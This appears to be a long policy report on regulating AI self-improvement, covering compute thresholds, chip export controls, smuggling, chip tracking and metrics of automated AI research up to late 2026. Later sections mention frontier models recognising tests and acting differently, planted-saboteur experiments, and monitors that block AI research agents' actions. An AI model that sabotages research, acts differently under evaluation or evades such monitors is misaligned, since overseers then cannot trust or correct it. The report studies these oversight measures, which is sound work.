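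Wilson's treaty would let countries agree on a procedure before they agreed on the danger, which is useful while the danger is still hypothetical. However, the experts would still need an identifiable sign of danger. Goertzel and a co-author doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between ordinary AI and AGI, and thought governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious to everyone that AGI was possible. By then there might be too little time left to negotiate a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation" because an arms race seemed one of the worst outcomes, but they did not know which form of regulation would work best.

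### Scherer's doubts and Chesterman's agency

Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) explained why rules that apply before any harm occurs would be hard to enforce. Scherer, an American lawyer, wrote that AI research can be discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, because its contributors can work in many places and under different laws. It can also be discrete, meaning that a developer can assemble a system from parts that other people wrote separately without knowing what the system would become. Finally, it can be opaque, because an outsider who examines the finished system may not be able to tell how it works.

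The first two are less true of frontier AI in 2026, when a handful of companies train the largest models in data centres that are hard to hide. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already suspected that advanced research would need investments large enough to detect. The last two still apply to self-improvement, and a company can keep its research discreet by deploying models internally, even if its data centres are visible.

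Scherer proposed using lawsuits instead of direct prohibitions, under a system he called "differential tort liability". Tort is the law under which injured people claim compensation. An agency would certify AI systems as safe, and the makers of certified systems would face limited liability. Makers of uncertified systems could still sell them but would be fully liable for any harm. Regulators would not have to find every developer in advance, because developers would have a financial reason to come forward. The proposal is poorly suited to self-improving AI, because a company using a model only for its own research may have no customers who could be injured, and no company could pay for a worldwide catastrophe.

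Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argued for more direct control by governments. In his 2021 book *We, the Robots?* he proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. Countries would get help with peaceful uses of AI in return for accepting limits on dangerous ones. National regulators would handle most regulation, and the agency would coordinate them and uphold a few international prohibitions, including one on AI that people could not control or contain.

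This addresses Scherer's point about contributors in different countries, since no national regulator can follow a project across borders. It does little to address his other three points. Chesterman acknowledged that nuclear energy involves specific materials and known processes, whereas AI is a vague term for many technologies. His agency would also have needed the consent of the countries where the leading companies work, and no government had created it by 2024.

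### Two statements aimed at self-improvement

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gathered AI researchers and others at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. They adopted the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. Under Principle 22, developers would have to apply "strict safety and control measures" to systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

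The participants did not say what those measures were or who would check them. The word "designed" also leaves a large loophole. A company that trains a general-purpose model and then uses it to write training code has not necessarily designed it to improve itself, even though the company and the model together form a self-improving loop.

Thousands of people signed the principles, including researchers from leading AI companies, but their signatures did not bind their employers. California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in a 2018 resolution that had no legal force. Principle 22 did not identify any particular work to stop, and no funder backed it. The biologists of 1974 also lacked legal power, but they named specific experiments and could turn to the NIH, which funded much of the research.

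The second statement was more precise. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines for AI systems. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line also applies to creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so unlike principle 22, it covers a model that builds a separate successor.

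Their red line would forbid full RSI but permit most of the early stage. A company would comply if its engineers started the research, helped with it and approved the results, even if they no longer had time to understand what they approved. The red line is also defined by what a system can do, so somebody would have to test for the ability before the system used it. The scientists recognised this and called for methods to turn the red lines into practical tests before there was a serious risk of crossing them.

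The signatories acted as individuals, and neither the American nor the Chinese government was a party. Most worked at universities and research institutes, so unlike the biologists of 1974, they could not stop the work themselves. They asked governments to make developers register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and to let foreign systems into their markets only if the home country's rules passed an international audit. The audit would need wide agreement between countries, but any government could require registration on its own if it chose a threshold that companies could measure and officials could check.

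## Computing power as the thing to count, 2023 to 2026

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wanted governments to register AI training above some threshold of computing power. The United States had adopted such a threshold five months earlier, and the European Union was about to do the same. Building a frontier model takes data, research ideas and computing power. People can copy data and ideas at almost no cost, but computing power comes from expensive, advanced chips that only a few companies can make.

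### The comparison with uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They point out that making either chips or enriched uranium takes an intricate industrial process, so a small group cannot do it in secret. Quantity also matters, because more fissile material allows a bigger explosion and more computing power usually gives a more capable model.

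As evidence, they report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But the models they compare differ up to a thousandfold in computing power. The correlation is a much weaker guide to how two models trained with similar amounts will compare, because the one with the better training method will score higher. Better training methods are one of the main things that AI research by AI systems could produce.

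Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the same comparison in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks chips would be easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers can build locks into them. Many phones already block unapproved software and become useless to a thief. An AI chip could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop after a licensed number of operations until a regulator renewed its permission. Aguirre would use such locks to cap the computing power behind any AI model, and would separately forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously. He concedes that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

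The comparison between chips and nuclear material is weakest in identifying what the material is for. An inspector can infer something about uranium's purpose from its enrichment level, since most power reactors need only a few per cent of uranium-235 and a bomb needs far more. An inspector can't do this with a chip, because the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and test ideas for the next model in the afternoon. Chips also emit no radiation for a detector at a port to pick up, and a customer can use one in another country by renting it over the internet, which is impossible with plutonium.

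Counting chips should be easier than counting plutonium, because each chip is a separate item that can carry a serial number. But the public numbers are still rough. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, does not consistently break down its sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, infers the numbers from revenue and prices, according to its *Methodology*. Epoch measures the total in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. In April 2026 it found a mistake that had inflated its worldwide total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%, according to its *Changelog*. An undercount of the same size would miss the equivalent of 100 clusters of 10,000 H100s each. Manufacturers know how many chips they have sold, so a government could get a much better count by requiring them to report it.

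The total also grows far faster than any stock of plutonium. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This growth makes the count harder to keep up to date, but it would make locks easier to introduce. If the worldwide stock grew at the same rate, today's chips would make up only about a sixth of it in two years, so a rule that applied only to new chips would soon cover most of the world's computing power.

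### How much computing a model takes

A simple formula estimates the training compute of a language model:

C = 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, N should count only the parameters in use.

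Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which is close to the largest model Meta released in 2024:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Suppose the company has 10,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the training takes 9 million seconds, or about 104 days.

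An inspector who visited during those 104 days could count the chips, check their serial numbers and see whether fast cables connected them, which large training runs need because the chips constantly exchange results. The inspector could also check the electricity meter. At about 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 7 megawatts. Training tends to draw steady power for weeks, whereas a public service is busier at some hours than others, but the difference would be harder to see if a company did both in the same building.

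The inspector would need the company's records to learn how many parameters the model had or how much data it was trained on. But the chip count does set an upper limit on the number of operations. If each of the 10,000 chips had run at its theoretical maximum of about 10^15 operations a second for the whole 104 days, together they would have performed 9 × 10^25 operations. The inspector could therefore be sure, without reading any code, that the company had not used 10^26 operations in that building during that time. Proving that it had stayed below 10^25 would require the records.

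Satellite images would show the inspector much less. A site with 10,000 chips uses no more power than many ordinary data centres and factories, and no image shows which chips are inside. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centres, which is plausible for the largest ones.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly set thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The table shows how long the example cluster would take to reach each one.

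| Rule | Threshold | Time on 10,000 chips | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | 289 days | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | 29 days | In force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | 289 days | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | 289 days | In force |
| Aguirre's proposed cap | 10^27 | About 8 years | No country has adopted it |

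President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government but did not ban anything. Companies training a model above the threshold had to disclose it, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. They also had to report any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, ten times the theoretical maximum speed of the cluster in the example. The government would have known about the largest machines before anyone trained a model on them. Because Biden had issued the order without a vote in Congress, Trump did not need one to revoke it, and he did so on his first day back in office.

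The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

SB 1047 would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold but mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

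### What a training threshold misses

Newsom's objection applies more strongly to self-improvement, because much of the work that improves the next model is not a large training run. Suppose a company runs a thousand small experiments of 10^22 operations each to find a better training method. Together they use 10^25 operations, which equals the European threshold, but each experiment uses only a thousandth of that amount.

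AI agents that write research code use inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. With 10^25 operations, the 400-billion-parameter model in the example could produce 12.5 trillion tokens, nearly as much text as it saw in training. A company could use all of that inference to develop its next model without coming any closer to a threshold that counts only training.

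Later stages of training cause a similar problem. After a model learns from its main body of text, companies train it further, for example by rewarding correct solutions. A law that counted only the first stage would miss these improvements. SB 53 counts later training, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes the computing power used to generate artificial training data. Research done beforehand, such as a faster program or a failed experiment that showed which training method to avoid, is still hard to count under both because it is not clearly part of training any one model.

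The threshold also takes effect late, because a company reaches it while training the successor, after its existing models have done their part of the research. As algorithms become more efficient, companies need less computing power for the same capability, so any fixed threshold becomes less useful every year.

A threshold can still pick out the companies that need supervision. A company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations has the money, chips and staff to automate research on a large scale. Regulators could apply rules to all of that company's research, including experiments far below the threshold. *Keep the Future Human* suggests that companies report the operations used in running models as well as in training them, at first as quarterly estimates and later as figures that the chips themselves could certify.

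### Export licences and rented chips

The United States already controls chip exports, though its purpose is to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. Sellers have needed a licence to ship them there since October 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues would extend these controls into a system like the one used to account for nuclear material. Sellers would identify the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers in their licence applications, and buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared inventory and check that chips declared broken were really out of use. Hendrycks and colleagues would not extend licensing to AI developers' safeguards, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

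How strict a licence is depends on the government that grants it, and American policy on chips has changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that this could allow up to a million chips. By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

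For years the licence requirements also did not cover renting computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had advised that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. The law firm WilmerHale quotes this guidance in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours became leading importers of AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres built to serve customers in China.

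A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Data centres anywhere in the world now need American permission before using the covered chips to give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule can apply to chips a data centre bought long ago if it starts using them for such a customer. Exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and a centre that cannot provide this information counts as a warning sign.

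At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the limit makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips but hinders small experiments much less. The limit counts linked data centres together, but a customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected ones. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought a bill was necessary.

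Export controls depend on where the user comes from. An American company can use hundreds of thousands of chips to automate its own research without applying for an export licence, because it is not exporting anything.

### How many chips go missing

The amount of smuggling indicates how well export controls track chips after they leave the manufacturer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power and would fill 66 clusters like the one in the example. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of those H100-equivalents. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling, so it deserves less confidence.

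Customs records support the claim that the trade is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Comparing the two records is a simple form of material accountancy, which checks whether one country's receipts match the other's shipments. The $3.2 billion gap doesn't prove smuggling, since countries sometimes classify goods differently, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

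On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where customers did not need licences at the time, and then had freight companies send the servers on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 servers whose packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination. Soon after the servers left, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

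In March prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over at least $2.5 billion of servers. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. One of them, a company co-founder, pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. If the allegation is true, the trick was the same as replacing nuclear fuel assemblies with dummies, and it shows that inspectors have to test the hardware as well as count it.

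Investigators uncovered these cases after the chips had gone. The cases reveal a weakness in the seller's paperwork, which the United States mostly relied on, but they do not show that chips are impossible to count. The paperwork records where a buyer promised to put a chip, not where the chip is now.

### Checking a chip's location

A chip can help prove where it is. A computer at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret code stored inside it, and the computer measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes two thousandths of a second, the chip can be no more than 300 km away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km from Singapore, would need at least about 30 thousandths of a second to answer a computer in Singapore. Hendrycks and colleagues think measurements from several places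 could locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in.

The method can show that a chip is near, but a slow reply may just mean a slow connection, and an unplugged chip does not reply. Someone who extracted the secret code could also answer from the wrong place. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such features would reduce smuggling without ending it. They would add the features by updating the firmware, the software closest to the hardware, so manufacturers would not have to redesign the chip. However, smugglers would have reason to avoid the update unless the chip stopped working without it.

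Nvidia's industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, told Congress in March 2026 that mandatory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

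On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That settles much of the argument about whether such tracking is feasible, but the programme is small and covers only one manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google uses for AI.

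### The chip bills in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require tracking of advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures against China, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Of those two measures, the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the best chips to China, and the Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make them.

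Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include all three measures in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures were likely to become law, but the final text was still secret and neither chamber had voted on it. Even the main terms were uncertain, as Eastland describes a ban on the best chips lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one.

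Under the version of the Chip Security Act that the committee approved, the Commerce Department could choose between on-site audits, location trackers and signed statements from the companies, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill is therefore weaker than its name suggests, since a signed statement would add little when the case against Lui centres on false documents. The budget office expected the work to need about ten more employees and $12 million up to 2031.

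Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones. Rehman claims no legal training, but unannounced inspections of pathogen laboratories found more of the serious violations, which supports the criticism. The department would have a year to require the first tracking measures. Stronger ones could take about four years: two for a study and two to put its findings into effect. The bill would also allow but not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. That record would be the most useful part of the law for anyone who later wanted to inspect AI research, though it would omit chips that never left the United States.

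### Checking what the chips have done

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out how inspectors could check what chips were used for as well as where they were. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, his paper, is named after a language model. Each chip would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint would not reveal the weights, but it would change whenever they changed. The company would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.

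An inspector would then pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the company which recorded run had produced each fingerprint. To test the answer, the inspector would rerun short stretches of that run and check whether they produced the same weights. A fingerprint that matched no record would suggest a hidden run. The scheme requires tamper-resistant chips. It also requires inspectors to know where all the chips are, which depends on the kind of tracking that Congress was still debating in December 2026.

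Random checks work well against large training runs. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and secretly trains a model on 10,000 of them, or one in 20. If every chip's memory still holds the fingerprint, an inspector who checks 60 chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used. For a secret experiment on 100 chips, the inspector would have to check about 6,000 for the same chance.

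A company automating its research might not need to hide anything. It could record every small experiment honestly, and the inspector would see only that it had trained a small model each time. When AI agents write code, their weights do not change, so the fingerprints of those weights would match a model the company had already declared. The inspector could tell which model was running, but not whether it was answering customers or designing its successor.

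## Measuring automated AI research and writing limits on it, 2025 to 2026

Chip checks cannot show what a company is using a model for, so a rule on self-improvement needs evidence from inside the company. It also needs a trigger, a measured level at which some duty or limit begins. The main candidate measures are the share of code that AI writes, the share of research it leads, its scores on research tasks, and how much faster AI progress has become.

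In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe 14 metrics that companies, governments or outside researchers could track, and how each can mislead. They advise using several together. For example, if AI took part in more of a company's high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

### Counting code

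The share of code written by AI is the easiest of these to count. Claude's share at Anthropic had passed 80% by May 2026, and contributors there merged eight times as much code per day that quarter as they had between 2021 and 2024.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, put the eightfold figure into several standard economic models (Kwa, 2026). All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the average researcher's total output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because a model can write 50 lines where a person would write 20. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

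The share of code written by AI would be a poor trigger for limits even if it were measured perfectly. It already exceeds 80% and has little room to rise, so it would barely differ between a company whose engineers still make all the decisions and one whose engineers make hardly any. It also includes a lot of ordinary programming. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's programming tool alone accounts for 4.5% of all public code contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and most of those have nothing to do with building better models.

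### AI's share of the research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude looked into how people did each type of task and how much AI helped, and a separate copy of Claude then rated each type.

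Epoch AI's rating scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI does large parts of a task under close direction at level 3. AI "leads" at level 4, completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

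Globaia, a website that compiles data on AI, reproduces the monthly figures Anthropic published for the months in between: 1% in March, then 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. A rule that took effect at 10% would have applied about two months after the share passed 1%.

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, for the ratings, so it compared them with ratings by staff. Claude gave the same level as the staff 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. When two members of staff rated the same task, they chose the same level only 35% of the time. Claude looks like a reasonable rater by comparison, but the low agreement between staff is a problem for anyone who wants to write the scale into law. If two people who know the work well usually disagree about its level, a company and its regulator will too, and the company will have better records to support its rating.

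The index also accounts only loosely for a task's importance. AI could lead a quarter of the work without producing a quarter of the progress, because one decision about what to research can matter more than a thousand small repairs. In Epoch AI's map of 62 research tasks, which Globaia also reproduces, AI already leads the writing of code and the launching of training runs, while people still choose what to work on and how to divide the computing power. Epoch calls these ratings best guesses. Levels 4 and 5 also differ partly in who approves the result, so a company could stay at level 4 by employing the "rubber stamps" that Cao warned about.

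OpenAI published a different set of figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), eleven days before Anthropic published its own. In it, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one day. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent use was spending over $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth over $7,000.

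These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a better training method. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's data on results are more modest. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

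Anthropic and OpenAI both used Epoch AI's work to classify their research, but nobody can compare the results because the companies report different measures. Anthropic reports a share of tasks, while OpenAI reports running time, spending and the amount of text its agents produce for each kind of work. A regulator could fix this fairly easily by requiring one definition, as a tax authority does for income, though the disagreement among Anthropic's staff suggests the definition would take some work.

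### Testing what a model can do

All these figures describe work that AI has already done. A company can test a model's research ability before anyone uses the model for research, so such a test is the natural trigger for a rule meant to act in advance.

AI systems quickly master the tests, which also leave out much of the job. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Chan and colleagues add that models may have seen the answers to public tests during training, and that real research has vaguer goals and takes longer. High scores can show that full automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

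A more realistic test gives AI a research question and lets experts judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since July. Still, the result fits OpenAI's data and Epoch AI's map, in which AI is much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones are worth doing.

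Chan and colleagues propose comparing people working alone, AI working alone and people working with AI on the same tasks. If the mixed teams did better than AI alone, people would still be contributing. But they might just be doing separate tasks in parallel, in which case a regulator could not learn from the comparison whether human supervision helps. The method also needs skilled researchers, who are expensive.

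A legal limit would change the incentives around these tests. AI companies now have good reason to publish high scores, which attract customers and staff. If a high score barred a company from using its best model for research, the company would prefer a lower score, and could get it by testing the model with poor tools or too little computing power. Chan and colleagues also warn that frontier models increasingly recognise tests for misbehaviour and act differently in them. An independent examiner with full access to the model would have to run any test that carried legal consequences.

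### How much faster progress has become

Regulators care about automation largely because it could make AI improve too fast for anyone to keep up, so they might prefer to measure directly how fast AI improves. The usual method is to plot a combined score from many tests over time and compare the slope before and after some date.

Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of training efficiency, and interviewed about 15 people. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute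 had not caused the speedup.

Anthropic had not previously reported a sustained doubling. Its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and a later one on Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic was using but had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. A regulator who tested only released models would also have had difficulty telling whether progress had sped up.

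The estimated slope depends on choices that look technical, such as which models to include and when to date the change. Globaia gives it as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. Adding other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. The date chosen for the change matters even more. In April, Anthropic estimated that the slope for its own models had risen 1.86-fold if the change came at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6. Few data points lay beyond the second date, so a single strong model made a large difference. A rule with its limit at "twice the normal rate" could have applied or not, depending on which comparison the company chose.

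It is harder still to say how much of the speedup comes from AI. METR's rough guess is about 80%. Speedups multiply, so if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its own contribution is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

and everything else contributes a factor of about 1.15, which gives roughly 2 when multiplied by 1.7. The other causes are real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. People could have invented those without any help from AI.

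Staff estimates are a poor substitute for measured progress because the two differ so much. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both that figure and METR's could be right, because people may use AI most for work that does little to speed up the whole project, and computing power limits how many experiments anyone can run. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey when it reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace researchers. METR's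 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence was not public.

The November assessment was much better informed, but outsiders still cannot check it. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the details, but not to sharing them with a regulator bound by secrecy, as inspectors of nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories are.

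Even with all the data, a limit triggered by measured speed would take effect late. METR needed about a year of scores to see the change, and it cannot yet tell a one-time jump from a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. A limit that required proof of the loop would start after the loop had been running for some time.

### Whether people can still check the work

The share of its research that a company automates does not determine how well the company understands that research. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose metrics for what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets.

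In one proposed experiment, a company would tell a model to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of its working environment, then count how often the company's monitoring caught the attempt. For another metric, companies would sample the code and analysis that AI produced and record the defects people found later, how serious they were and how long they took to discover. Companies would also list the actions AI systems may take without anyone's approval, which is simple to do and gives an inspector something specific to verify. Time-tracking software could record how long researchers spend reviewing AI's work, though many would dislike it.

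According to Anthropic's September figures, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any moment on its most-used internal platform, and they made over a billion decisions in August. An automatic monitor checked each action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The figures alone can't show whether the blocking rate was low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed things. Testing the monitor with a planted saboteur, as in the experiments above, could help settle that.

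*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes testing whether staff still understand the work, notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set values at which its published metrics would trigger limits. It also notes that Chan and colleagues offer no clear cut-off.

Governments could start by collecting the numbers in confidence. Chan and colleagues suggest gathering data on AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power, and the share of their research budget spent on computing. That share could rise as AI replaces paid researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. The division of computing power has already proved awkward to examine. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of July, but it dropped a planned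 check of this division by METR before METR had reached any conclusions.

### The thresholds companies set themselves

All three leading American developers have written documents that define dangerous levels of self-improvement. The table gives the definitions from their 2025 versions.

| Document | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
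| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | "Dramatic acceleration", equal to two years of average 2018 to 2024 progress in one year |

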